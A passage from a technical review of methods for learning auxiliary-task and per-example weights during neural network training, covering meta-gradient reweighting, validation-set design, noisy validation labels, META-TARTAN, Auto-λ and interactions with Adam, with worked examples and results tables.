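Results from an experiment on handwritten digits were consistent with the direction of the bounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues corrupted training labels with 50% probability and used 2,000 validation images to reweight the training data. With 32 training steps per weight update, test error began to rise after about 3,000 updates. In a separate comparison, a validation set of 500 images gave higher validation and test errors.

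Learning ten task weights is less likely to overfit the validation data than learning thousands of example weights, because ten task weights can only combine ten gradients at each step. Training directly on the validation examples carries the highest risk of overfitting. When Yang and colleagues trained on their AMC validation problems, the model improved more on those problems than it did with their selection method, but the improvement did not carry over to the test exams.

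Hwang, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Auxiliary Learning for Graph Neural Networks via Meta-Learning*, met the problem with auxiliary tasks and tried cross-validation as a remedy. Their networks learned from graphs of users, songs, films and people. The end task in the relevant experiment was to predict which items a user of the music service Last.fm would like. The auxiliary tasks were to predict whether a given chain of relations, such as two items sharing an actor, connected two points of the graph. A small weighting network set each example's weight from its loss, its task and its label. Each update went as follows:

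1. Draw a batch of end-task examples and a batch of auxiliary examples, and divide the end-task batch into three folds.
2. Take a trial training step on two of the folds and the auxiliary batch, then compute the meta-gradient on the remaining fold.
3. Repeat this with each of the other folds as validation data, combine the three meta-gradients, and update the weighting network.
4. Take the real training step on both full batches with the new weights.

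The table gives the AUC on the Last.fm data for five types of graph network, averaged over three runs.

| Network | End task only | Learned weights, no cross-validation | Learned weights, three folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.830 |
| GAT | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| GIN | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.836 |
| SGC | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.783 |
| GTN | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Without cross-validation, the learned weights did worse than ignoring the auxiliary tasks in two of the five networks, and the average gain was 0.004. With three-fold cross-validation, the average gain was 0.019. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, which is plausible, although combining three meta-gradients also reduces ordinary noise in each update. Using three folds roughly triples the computation needed for the meta-gradient.

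Validating on folds of the end-task data also has a weakness when fine-tuning on a small dataset. Every end-task example is used in the real training step, so from the second pass onwards, the model has already trained on the examples in the validation fold. The folds stop the weights from depending on one small sample, but unlike a fixed set that is never used for training, they can't be used to detect that the model has memorised the end task.

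### When the validation labels are wrong

Validation labels may not need to be clean under some kinds of noise. In *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) kept the usual loss for training but used mean absolute error for validation. For label $c$, this loss is $\ell(c) = 2(1-u_c)$, where $u_c$ is the probability the model gives class $c$. Its sum over all $K$ possible labels is $2K-2$ whatever the model predicts, so the gradient of the sum is zero.

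Suppose that with probability $\eta$ a random draw from all $K$ classes replaces the correct label $y$. The expected gradient on the noisy label $\tilde{y}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \ell(\tilde{y})\right] = (1-\eta)\,\nabla \ell(y) + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \nabla \ell(c) = (1-\eta)\,\nabla \ell(y)$$

If a loss has the same sum over all labels whatever the model predicts, uniform noise in the validation labels shortens the validation gradient without changing its direction. This holds whatever is wrong with the training labels. Estimating the shorter gradient with the same relative precision takes more examples, about 2.8 times as many at $\eta = 0.4$ if their spread stays the same. The usual logarithmic loss does not have a constant sum. Its sum is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability, so uniform noise favours training data that make the model less confident.

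The argument fails if all mislabeled examples of a class $y$ get the same wrong label, $T(y)$. The expected gradient is then $(1-\eta)\nabla\ell(y) + \eta\nabla\ell(T(y))$, and with more than two classes the second term generally changes the direction. Ghosh and Lan point out that this change would average out over all possible choices of $T$, but a real dataset contains only one pattern of confusion.

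They tested the idea with 1,000 validation images and a small network that set each training example's weight from its loss. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Noise in the labels | Dataset | Clean validation, usual loss | Noisy validation, usual loss | Noisy validation, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 60% | CIFAR-10 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Uniform, 60% | CIFAR-100 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
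| Two wrong classes, 40% | CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
| Two wrong classes, 40% | CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| One wrong class, 30% | CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 88.7 |
| One wrong class, 30% | CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 66.7 |

Under uniform noise, absolute error compensated for the lack of clean validation labels, as the proof implies. Under the other kinds of noise, it made little difference on CIFAR-100 and worsened results on CIFAR-10, where using the usual loss with noisy validation labels worked at least as well as using clean validation data.

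Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a broader condition in *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*. If the correct label remains the most frequent one within every class, the best possible classifier is the same for noisy and clean data, so a large enough noisy validation set can identify it. They used this to correct image labels rather than to weight tasks. A consistent mistake, such as swapped columns, violates the condition, and no choice of validation loss can fix that.

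Absolute error has another drawback for weighting tasks. Its gradient equals the usual gradient multiplied by $2u_y$, so if two examples have usual gradients of equal length, one whose correct label has a probability of 0.01 counts a ninetieth as much as one at 0.9. The validation examples that the model still gets badly wrong, where auxiliary data might help most, therefore hardly affect the weights. A hundred or so validation examples can be enough, so checking their labels by hand is usually better than using absolute error. If 100 random examples have no wrong labels, the label error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence.

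### Dividing the data

Labelled end-task data have four jobs, and each needs its own part. For 2,000 examples, a reasonable division is:

| Part | Examples | Use | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,200 | Adjusts the parameters | As they come |
| Weight-setting | 150 | Supplies the validation gradient | Checked by hand |
| Model selection | 250 | Chooses step sizes and when to stop | Preferably checked |
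| Test | 400 | Measures the final model once | Checked by hand |

The weight-setting part can be the smallest, because it only has to supply a gradient direction. Measuring accuracy takes more examples. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 test examples and 4 with 400. If there are only a few hundred labelled examples in total, it is better to keep the test set and choose the weights by cross-validation on the rest. Ren and colleagues also separated weight-setting from model selection, tuning their baselines on 5,000 further images with the same label noise as the training data.

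Examples from the same document, patient or author should stay in the same split, and near copies of validation or test examples should be removed from the auxiliary datasets. The validation examples used to set the weights should also stay out of training, because the meta-gradient shrinks once the model has fitted them. *Optimsyn* took its validation examples from the test portion of the medical benchmark MedQA, which was also one of its six evaluations, so its results on the other five are better evidence than its MedQA result.

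The clearest sign of a failed split is that the loss keeps falling on the weight-setting part while it rises on the model-selection part. A gap between the two losses does not prove overfitting, because one sample may be easier. In the Countdown experiment by Yang and colleagues, random selection scored 14.1% on the validation problems and 10.4% on the test problems, even though it never used the validation problems. The gap in a run with uniform weighting is a useful baseline.

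Another check is to draw a second weight-setting sample and repeat the run. If a task's weight is high with one sample and near zero with the other, the sample is too small or too uneven. A weight-setting loss close to zero early in training suggests that copies of the weight-setting examples have leaked into the training data, especially if one auxiliary dataset has most of the weight. None of these checks can detect a mismatch with real use, because all four parts of the data share it. Detecting it requires a fresh sample of the inputs that users send.

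## Turning alignment scores into task weights during training

An alignment score indicates whether to raise or lower one task's weight at one moment of training. Implementers must also choose how far and how often to move the weight, and what to do if it falls below zero. Dery and colleagues made one set of these choices in META-TARTAN, which they published alongside MT-TARTAN, a version with uniform weights.

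### One iteration of META-TARTAN

Before training starts, each task gets a new head with random parameters on top of the shared body, and all tasks get the same raw weight $r_i$. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. Draw one training batch from the end task and one from every auxiliary task.
2. Compute each task's loss on its own batch, then the gradient $g_i$ of that loss for the shared body and a separate gradient for the task's head.
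3. Draw a batch from the trusted validation set and compute its gradient for the body, $g_{\text{val}}$, through a separate validation head that keeps the end task's weight from crowding out the others.
4. Update every raw weight: $r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta_w \cos(g_{\text{val}}, g_i)$.
5. Convert the raw weights into task weights with a softmax, $w_i = e^{r_i} / \sum_k e^{r_k}$, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one.
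6. Move the body against the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i g_i$, and move each head against its own unweighted gradient.

The fourth step departs from the published pseudocode, which updates every auxiliary weight with the end task's gradient. This is apparently a misprint for each task's own gradient. The pseudocode as printed would add the same number to all the raw weights. A softmax depends only on the differences between raw weights, so the task weights would stay equal, but in the paper's experiments they changed a great deal.

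The heads take unweighted steps, so an auxiliary head keeps learning even if its task has almost no weight. With weighted steps, a task that lost weight early would have a half-trained head, and its later gradients would be a poor guide to the task's usefulness. *When Losses Align* (Karpukhin and Savchenko, 2026) also trains its heads with unweighted steps. It uses alignment scores to weight several pre-training losses for models of event sequences, such as bank transactions or hospital records.

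### Inner product or cosine

The derivative of the validation loss is an inner product of two gradients, but META-TARTAN uses their cosine, which divides out their lengths. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no raw weight can move by more than $\eta_w$ in one step, and a step size that works for one set of tasks has a fair chance of working for another.

Han, An and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Transfer Learning on Graph Neural Networks*, provide some evidence for this advantage. They trained a small network by meta-gradient to convert a task's cosine, loss and type into a weight. One end task was to predict the research field of academic papers, scored by NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. When they multiplied one or both auxiliary losses by five, their method scored between 0.464 and 0.465, close to its original 0.463. SELAR, a similar weighting network without the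 cosines, fell from 0.462 to between 0.455 and 0.459, about the same as the model's score without auxiliary tasks (0.458).

The cosine score ignores a gradient's length, but the parameter update still depends on it. At the same weight, a task with a gradient ten times as long moves the body ten times as far. Rescaling all task gradients to a common length before summing them solves this, because their inner products are then proportional to the cosines.

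The length of a gradient is also useful. In *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing*, Fan, Grangier and Ablin (2024) used inner products to set the proportions of different kinds of web text in pre-training. They argue that once a model has learned a dataset well, its gradient on that dataset becomes short, so the inner product shrinks and weight moves to data from which the model can still learn. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so it lacks this protection against overfitting on a small auxiliary dataset.

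The inner product of gradients from two independent batches is correct on average, but the cosine is biased towards zero because noise lengthens the gradients. If the noise in a task's batch gradient is three times as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it, the measured cosine is about a third of the true one. If the validation gradient is equally noisy, the measured cosine falls to a tenth of the true one. Weighting by cosine therefore gives a task with noisy gradients less weight than an equally helpful task with clean ones.

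Using only the sign of the cosine discards too much information. Han and colleagues also tested the cosine rule from the OL-AUX comparisons by fine-tuning pre-trained graph networks to recommend music and books. The table gives the average gain over training without auxiliary tasks, across three network types.

| Method | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.46% | 2.65% |
| Drop if cosine is negative | −0.19% | 0.37% |
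| Learned from cosine, loss and task type | 1.31% | 4.31% |

In Han and colleagues' experiment on academic papers, the cosines fluctuated between about −0.3 and 0.9 in training from scratch, but only between −0.2 and 0.4 in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the learned weights followed the cosines weakly or even moved the opposite way. Han and colleagues conclude that tasks with small cosines can still help. A single cosine near zero is therefore a poor reason to drop a task, particularly in fine-tuning.

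### Shared body or all parameters

Including the heads leaves an auxiliary task's inner product unchanged but lowers its cosine, because the head's gradient adds length. If an auxiliary gradient has length 1 in the body and length 2 in the head, the cosine over all parameters is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. A word-prediction head has an output for every word in the vocabulary, so its gradient could easily be that long. META-TARTAN avoids this by comparing gradients only in the shared body.

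Karpukhin and Savchenko compare gradients with respect to the embedding, the list of numbers that the body passes to the heads, which avoids a full backward pass through the body for every loss. Their method lengthened an epoch, one pass through the data, by 34% on average. But the shortcut relies on all the losses using the same inputs. If the tasks come from separate datasets, the embeddings belong to different examples, and an inner product between their gradients has no clear meaning.

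### Softmax or clipping at zero

Suppose the end task has a cosine of 0.5, a helpful auxiliary task 0.2 and a harmful one −0.3. The raw weights start at 0 and the weight step $\eta_w$ is 0.1, so after one update they are 0.05, 0.02 and −0.03. The table compares the softmax with a simpler rule that sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by their sum.

| Rule | End task | Helpful task | Harmful task |
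|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, after 1 step | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.319 |
| Softmax, after 100 steps with the same cosines | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| Clipping and normalising, from the first step | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |

The softmax is slow to remove the harmful task, which keeps more than 1% of the weight for 55 steps. It also gradually removes the helpful task, whose weight peaks at 0.340 after six steps and then declines because the task's cosine is below the weighted average from then on.

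Adding to a raw weight multiplies the task weight, so each step multiplies $w_i$ by $e^{\eta_w \cos_i}$ before rescaling. Fan and colleagues derive the same update with inner products in place of cosines. They treat it as a case of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to weights that must stay positive and sum to one. (Their pseudocode has a minus sign in the exponent where their derivation has a plus. With the minus sign, the most harmful data would gain the most weight.) In the example, the ratio of the end task's weight to the helpful task's grows by a factor of $e^{0.03}$ at every step, so it doubles about every 23 steps.

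A different formula that also makes the weights sum to one would still give one task all the weight, only later. To first order, a training step lowers the validation loss in proportion to $\sum_i w_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is task $i$'s alignment score. Because this sum is linear in the weights, it is largest when the task with the highest score has all the weight. Only changes in the scores during training can prevent this outcome.

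Karpukhin and Savchenko therefore constrain the length of the combined gradient instead of the sum of the weights. They look for the non-negative weights that maximise

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i^\top g_{\text{val}}}{\left\lVert \sum_i w_i\, g_i \right\rVert}$$

which makes the combined gradient point as nearly as possible in the direction of the validation gradient. If the three task gradients in the example have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the solution is exactly the clipped cosines. The combined gradient then has a cosine of 0.539 with the validation gradient, against 0.5 for the end task alone, so a step of the same length lowers the validation loss by about 8% more.

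Assuming that the gradients are at right angles is a strong assumption. If the helpful task's gradient instead has a cosine of 0.4 or more with the end task's training gradient, the best weight for the helpful task is zero, because it adds nothing that the end task's own data lack. Scores calculated one task at a time cannot reveal this overlap.

In Karpukhin and Savchenko's experiments with a recurrent network, the choice of constraint made little difference. Their quality score, averaged over five datasets, was 77.48 without a constraint, 77.67 with weights that sum to one, and 77.94 with a fixed gradient length, compared with 77.51 for equal weights. After supervised fine-tuning of the whole model, equal weights reached 78.00 and learned weights 78.20.

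Clipping can give weight to a useless task, because noise makes the task's score positive about half the time and clipping sets the negative scores to zero, so they no longer cancel the positive ones. If the task's true cosine is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, its clipped cosine averages about 0.04. Alongside tasks with cosines of 0.5 and 0.2, it would get around 5% of the weight. Averaging scores over several steps before clipping reduces this unwanted weight. If no score is positive, the clipped scores sum to zero and can't be normalised, so the code needs a fallback, such as training on the end task alone.

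Shrinking the raw weights slightly before each update also keeps the softmax from pushing the helpful task's weight toward zero. With 5% shrinkage, the raw weights in the example level off at 1.0, 0.4 and −0.6, which gives task weights of 0.571, 0.313 and 0.115. The drawback is that the harmful task also keeps some weight.

Any rule that makes the weights sum to one also ties the auxiliary weight to the end task's learning rate. Milanesio and colleagues worked this out for their linear network. With weight $\beta$ on the auxiliary task and $1-\beta$ on the end task, the end-task error settles at

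$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0\left(1 - \beta - \rho^2 \beta(1-2\beta)\right)$$

where $\rho$ is again the correlation between the tasks. For an unrelated task, $\rho = 0$ and the error is $\epsilon_0(1-\beta)$, so it falls as the useless task gains weight. The whole improvement comes from smaller steps on the end task, which average out more label noise. A comparison between normalised weights and end-task training alone is therefore fair only if both have a tuned learning rate.

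### Step size, update frequency and noise

Dery and colleagues tried weight steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. In the example, the ratio of the end task's weight to the helpful task's doubles after 23 updates with a step of 0.1, but after 231 with a step of 0.01. One pass through their citation dataset takes about 13 batches of 128 examples, so 231 updates take almost 18 passes. In a short fine-tuning run, a small step therefore leaves the weights nearly uniform.

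META-TARTAN updates the weights at every step, whereas Fan and colleagues updated them only every 100 steps, mainly to save computation. Each set of weights then has to suit the next 100 steps, so a sudden change is riskier. When they trained a model with 125 million parameters on only 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from each kind of text, the weights jumped from one kind of text to another and the loss on the target text spiked. They stabilised training with a moving average that kept 90% of the old weights and added 10% of the new ones at each update. The averaging did no harm when data were unlimited.

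But averaging the weights also slows adaptation. After ten updates, or 1,000 training steps, the averaged weights reflect only 65% of a sudden change. That is a short time in pre-training, but about 76 passes through the citation dataset. For small datasets, it makes more sense to score the tasks every few steps and average the scores over a short window.

A larger validation batch also helps. *DRIVE* (2026), which weights individual examples when fine-tuning image models, computes the validation gradient on the full validation set at every step. This is often practical with about a hundred validation examples. It removes the variation between validation batches, but not the error from having a small validation set. *DRIVE* also scores each example on a second validation set that represents the abilities the model had before fine-tuning, and task weighting could use the same approach to protect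 general abilities.

Fan and colleagues sample training examples from each task in proportion to its weight, rather than multiplying its loss by the weight. The gradient is the same on average, and it is less noisy for a given number of examples because no computation goes into examples that barely count. But a task with a low weight rarely appears in the training batches, so scoring it requires extra batches.

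### Training with Adam

All of these rules assume plain gradient steps, but Dery and colleagues trained with Adam. As the derivation showed, Adam's rescaling of each parameter's update can reverse the sign of an alignment score. The rescaling also interferes with the task weights.

When only one task affects a parameter and its gradient is constant, a constant task weight cancels out in Adam, because Adam divides the weighted gradient by the root of a running average of its square. Weights of 0.5 and 0.05 therefore produce the same step. If the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.05 during training, the step shrinks to a tenth of its size at first, then grows back as the running average adjusts to the smaller gradients. At Adam's usual setting, it reaches 16% of its old size after 1,000 steps and 78% after 5,000. When several tasks affect a parameter, their relative weights still matter, but the total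 size of the step hardly depends on the weights.

Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem in *MAdam* for methods that balance several tasks. They argue that because the running average contains the past weights, it weakens the effect of deliberately changing them. In a test with two parameters, they switched the weights partway through training. Adam stayed near the optimum for the old weights, while their modified Adam moved to the new one.

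Their correction keeps a separate running average for the product of every pair of task gradients, combines these averages using the current weights, and rescales the total gradient before passing it to Adam. It lowered the average error of a fixed weighting from 10.99 to 10.00 on a problem with seven prediction tasks, one for each joint of a robot arm, but made each step 12–19% slower. The improvement under fixed weights suggests that old weights in the running average are only part of the problem. None of the methods they tested learns its weights from an end task's validation loss, so the benefit for META-TARTAN is unknown. Memory is also a serious obstacle, because ten tasks need 55 running averages, each as large as the shared body.

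*MetaOPD* (2026) instead differentiates through the optimiser. It learns a weight for every token when one language model is trained to imitate another. At each training step, it makes a trial update with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and differentiates through the updated running averages and the clipping of large gradients. It then discards the trial update and makes the real one with the new weights. The derivative is exact for the optimiser in use, but it covers only a single step.

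For weighting a few tasks, the Adam version of the alignment score is a correction that requires less computation. It adds almost no overhead because the optimiser already stores the running average it needs. It corrects the scores but not the delayed effect on the weights.

### META-TARTAN's results

Dery and colleagues tested META-TARTAN on their citation and chemical–protein tasks and on a third task, classifying relations between entities in scientific articles, which had 3,219 training examples. The auxiliary task was always masked-word prediction, using text from the end task's training examples, from other papers in the same field, or from both. The other papers supplied ten times as much data as the end task. The table gives F1 scores with standard deviations in brackets.

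| Auxiliary text | Weights | Seeds | Citations | Scientific relations | Chemicals and proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Uniform | 10 | 70.48 (4.42) | 80.81 (0.74) | 84.29 (0.63) |
| Own | Learned | 10 | 70.08 (4.70) | 81.48 (0.82) | 84.49 (0.50) |
| Own and other papers | Uniform | 10 | 71.58 (1.65) | 81.02 (1.24) | 83.77 (0.60) |
| Own and other papers | Learned | 10 | 71.05 (2.37) | 81.41 (1.70) | 83.38 (0.89) |
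| Other papers | Uniform | 3 | 69.27 (0.96) | 81.53 (0.99) | 80.26 (3.79) |
| Other papers | Learned | 3 | 71.19 (4.88) | 82.08 (1.19) | 82.31 (0.75) |

Whenever the auxiliary text included the task's own text, learned and uniform weights scored about the same. When it came only from other papers, learned weights scored 1.9, 0.6 and 2.1 points higher. Dery and colleagues attribute this lead to the mixed usefulness of that text, which gives the weights more to correct. The explanation is reasonable, but each lead is smaller than its standard error (about 2.9, 0.9 and 2.2 points). On the chemical–protein task, the learned weights only brought the score back to that of RoBERTa fine-tuned without any auxiliary task (82.10).

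Joint training made a clearer difference than the choice of weights. Training first to predict masked words in the task's own text and then fine-tuning gave scores of 67.74, 79.53 and 82.17. Training on both tasks at once with uniform weights raised these scores by 2.7, 1.3 and 2.1 points, all statistically significant gains. Dery and colleagues also tried a handful of other fixed weights, but none did significantly better than uniform weights.

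A small image experiment gave a similar result. The end task was to distinguish five kinds of medium-sized mammals, and the auxiliary task was to classify 95 other kinds of objects. Over three seeds, accuracy was 51.3% with uniform weights and 52.3% (standard deviation 3.8) with learned weights.

META-TARTAN learned very similar weights for all three text tasks. When both sources of text were available, it gave far more weight to text from other papers than to the end task or the task's own text. Dery and colleagues suggest that the variety of text from other papers counteracts overfitting. If the pattern holds for other end tasks, fixed weights copied from one run could replace much of the weight learning in the next, but they did not test this.

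### Auto-λ

*Auto-λ* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2022) reported larger gains with a related method. Its meta-loss sums the validation losses of the tasks the user selects as primary. With one primary task, this is the same bilevel problem as before, and with all tasks selected, it becomes ordinary multi-task learning.

Each iteration takes a trial step with the current weights and computes the gradient of the meta-loss at the trial parameters, $u$. Auto-λ then returns to the original parameters, $\theta$, and estimates each task's score from two values of its training loss:

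$$a_i \approx \frac{L_i(\theta + \varepsilon u) - L_i(\theta - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If moving along the validation gradient raises a task's training loss, the two losses agree about which direction is uphill, so the task gains weight. For $L_1$ in the earlier two-parameter example, $u$ is $(1.8, 1.8)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two loss values are 0.5366 and 0.4646, and the formula gives 3.6, the score from the exact one-step derivative.

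The formula uses only losses, so two extra evaluations can score all the tasks without a separate gradient for each. In the paper's experiments, the resulting weights differed from directly computed ones by less than 0.05 on average, and training was about 2.3 times as fast as with direct computation. It still took about three times as long as training with equal weights.

The weights in Auto-λ have no upper limit and do not have to sum to one. They start at 0.1, and this low starting point is crucial. As a check, Liu, James and colleagues added an auxiliary task with nothing to learn, predicting random noise from photographs of rooms. All three real tasks were primary. The last column gives the average improvement over separate single-task models.

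| Starting weight | Weight step | Final weights of real tasks | Final weight of noise task | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.06–1.26 | 0.12 | 9.66% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.95–1.10 | 0.02 | 8.98% |
| 1.0 | 0.0001 | 2.00–2.11 | 1.00 | 1.42% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10.3–10.5 | 0.23 | 5.04% |

The noise task's weight barely moved from its starting value. A useless task's gradient is unrelated to the validation gradient, so its scores average out to about zero and nothing pushes its weight down. If weights start low, a task's weight becomes large only if its gradient tends to align with the validation gradient. Under a softmax, a useless task's weight would still shrink as the other weights grew. The absolute size of an Auto-λ weight has little meaning, since a weight step ten times as large produced real-task weights nearly ten times as large in the table.

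In the main auxiliary-task experiments, Liu, James and colleagues trained a separate model for each primary task, with the other tasks as auxiliaries. They again used the cosine rule for comparison. The room and street experiments also included the noise task.

| Setting | Measure | Single task | Cosine rule | Auto-λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms: label every pixel | Overlap, % | 43.37 | 45.01 | 47.80 |
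| Rooms: estimate depth | Error | 52.24 | 42.06 | 40.27 |
| Rooms: estimate surface angles | Error | 22.40 | 24.12 | 23.09 |
| Streets: label every pixel | Overlap, % | 56.20 | 55.76 | 57.89 |
| CIFAR-100: 20 image-classification tasks | Accuracy, % | 82.19 | 82.58 | 84.92 |
| Ten simulated robot-arm tasks | Success, % | 55.0 | 65.2 | 72.8 |

Auto-λ beat the cosine rule in every row. But on surface angles it still did worse than a model trained on that task alone, so it reduced negative transfer there without eliminating it. All the results are averages of only two runs. The models also learned from scratch, which probably leaves more room for auxiliary tasks to help than fine-tuning does.

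The robot experiment also overstates the value of the weights, because it compares ten specialised models with methods that may use only one. A single model trained on all ten tasks succeeded 60.1% of the time with equal weights and 69.3% with Auto-λ. The largest gain over single-task training was on putting money into a safe, where the success rate rose from 31% to 75% with the specialised model.

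Auto-λ took its validation batches from the training set, using different examples from those in the current training batch. This gave an improvement of 9.66% in the noise experiment, compared with 8.17% when the same batch was used for training and validation. Separate batches reduce shared noise, but they cannot be used to detect memorisation after the first pass, because the model has already trained on the validation examples.

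Liu, James and colleagues also tested Auto-λ on 40 facial attributes, using strong regularisation to limit overfitting. None of the other multi-task methods compared did better than equal weights. Auto-λ improved only marginally on equal weights with all 40 attributes as primary tasks, but its gain was clearer with one primary attribute at a time.

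## Weighting single examples as well as whole tasks

A task weight applies equally to every example in a dataset. Suppose 80% of an auxiliary dataset's labels are right and 20% are wrong, and that correctly labelled examples have an average alignment score of +1 while mislabelled ones average −2. The task's score is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the weight rises for all its examples, including the mislabelled ones. If the mislabelled examples average −5 instead, the task's score is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the weight falls towards zero and the model loses the correctly labelled examples that would have helped.

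Examples can also differ in usefulness even when every label is correct. *Auxiliary Learning with Joint Task and Data Scheduling* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bird classifier that has beak detection as an auxiliary task. A picture of a bird's face is helpful, but a picture of its back contributes little.

Giving each example its own weight solves both problems in principle. The one-step derivation stays the same, except that the gradient of one example's loss replaces the task's gradient.

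### Learning to reweight

Ren and colleagues designed their method for a single noisy dataset and a small clean one. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of clean validation examples.
2. Set the weight of every training example to zero and form the weighted training loss.
3. Take a virtual gradient step on this loss. With all weights at zero the parameters do not move, but the software records how they would move if a weight rose.
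4. Compute the validation loss at the virtual parameters and differentiate it with respect to each example's weight.
5. Reverse the signs of these derivatives and set any negative results to zero.
6. Divide the results by their sum, or leave all the weights at zero if the sum is zero.
7. Take the real training step from the original parameters with the new weights.

The virtual step does not change the parameters, so the exact derivative equals the first-order approximation, and both are proportional to the example's alignment score. Dividing by the sum cancels the weight step size, so the method adds no step size to tune.

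An example's weight is computed from scratch each time the example appears in a batch, whereas META-TARTAN adds up a task's scores over the whole run. Recomputing the weights saves storage and lets them adapt at once, but each weight depends on the gradient of a single example, so it is much noisier than a task's score.

For a fully connected layer, the score has a simple interpretation. The gradient of the layer's parameters is the product of the layer's input, $z$, and an error signal, $g$, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The alignment score of training example $j$ with validation example $v$ therefore splits into two factors per layer:

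$$a_{jv} = \sum_{l} \left(z_{j,l}^\top z_{v,l}\right)\left(g_{j,l}^\top g_{v,l}\right)$$

An example gains weight if its inputs to a layer resemble those of the validation example and its error signal points in a similar direction. In the last layer of a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the error signal is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. Suppose the validation example is a picture of a cat, and the model predicts cat with probability 0.6, dog with 0.3 and bird with 0.1. The error signal is $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$. A similar training picture with the same predictions and the label "cat" has the same error signal, and the dot product of the two signals is 0.26. If the training picture is labeled "dog" instead, its error signal is $(0.6, -0.7, 0.1)$ and the dot product is −0.44, so the last layer's contribution lowers the example's weight.

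If a training picture's inputs have nothing in common with those of any validation example, the first factor is near zero and the label hardly affects the score. The score therefore doesn't measure label quality for kinds of input that are missing from the validation set.

Ren and colleagues estimate that their method takes about three times as much computation as normal training. The virtual step and the validation loss each need a forward and a backward pass. Computing the derivative with respect to the example weights needs another pass back through the first backward pass, and the real step needs one more backward pass. A smaller validation batch reduces the computation.

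### How much of the gain comes from the meta-gradient

In the main experiment, Ren and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels uniformly and used 1,000 clean images as validation data. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

| Method | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0 | 67.97 | 50.66 |
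| Random example weights | 0 | 86.06 | 58.01 |
| Clean images alone | 1,000 | 46.64 | 9.94 |
| Plain training, then fine-tuning on clean images | 1,000 | 78.66 | 54.52 |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning on clean images | 1,000 | 86.55 | 58.54 |
| Learned example weights | 1,000 | 86.92 | 61.34 |

Random weighting is the most informative baseline. It draws a number from a normal distribution for each example in a batch, sets negative numbers to zero, and divides the results by their batch total. About half the examples therefore drop out of each step, regardless of their labels. This method uses no clean images, yet it achieved 95% of the improvement that learned weights made over plain training on CIFAR-10, and 69% on CIFAR-100.

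The fairest baseline is random weights followed by fine-tuning, because it also uses the clean images. The meta-gradient outperforms it by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points on CIFAR-100, where the learned result has a 95% confidence interval of ±2.1 points.

Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, limiting overfitting. This is plausible, because a network that trains for long enough memorises wrong labels, and constantly changing weights make memorising harder. The correct label remains the most common one under uniform noise, so a network that doesn't memorise tends to learn the right answer.

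With 40% of labels flipped to a single background class, random weights were much less useful. Compared with plain training, they raised accuracy from 59.54% to 69.51% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 37.82% to 36.56% on CIFAR-100. Learned weights reached 86.73% and 59.30% using ten clean images per class, but stopping plain training early and then fine-tuning on the same clean images gave 85.19% and 55.22%. The meta-gradient itself therefore contributed closer to 1.5 and 4 points than to the full 27- and 21-point gains over plain training.

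The reported gains also depend heavily on how well the baseline is trained. In *Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 40% uniform noise, using a smaller network and a smoothly declining learning rate. Plain training reached 84.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.28% on CIFAR-100. Learning to reweight reached 84.66% and 47.06%, which is 0.28 points higher on CIFAR-10 and about ten points lower on CIFAR-100.

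Example weights can also correct for rare classes. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten fours from nines when nines outnumbered fours by 200 to 1. With ten balanced validation images, the error rate rose by only about 2%, while the usual remedies and random weights did far worse. Results conflict on harder images, from a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. Shu, Xie and colleagues (*Meta-Weight-Net*, 2019) found that learning to reweight raised accuracy from 70.36% to 74.16%, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues, using the same type of network, found that it lowered accuracy from 69.77% to 51.15%.

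### Meta-Weight-Net: a function from loss to weight

Older methods often set an example's weight by a fixed rule based on its loss. If the labels are noisy, a high loss suggests a wrong label, so the weight should fall as the loss rises. If some classes are rare, a high loss suggests an example that needs more attention, so the weight should rise with the loss. The user therefore has to know in advance which problem the data have.

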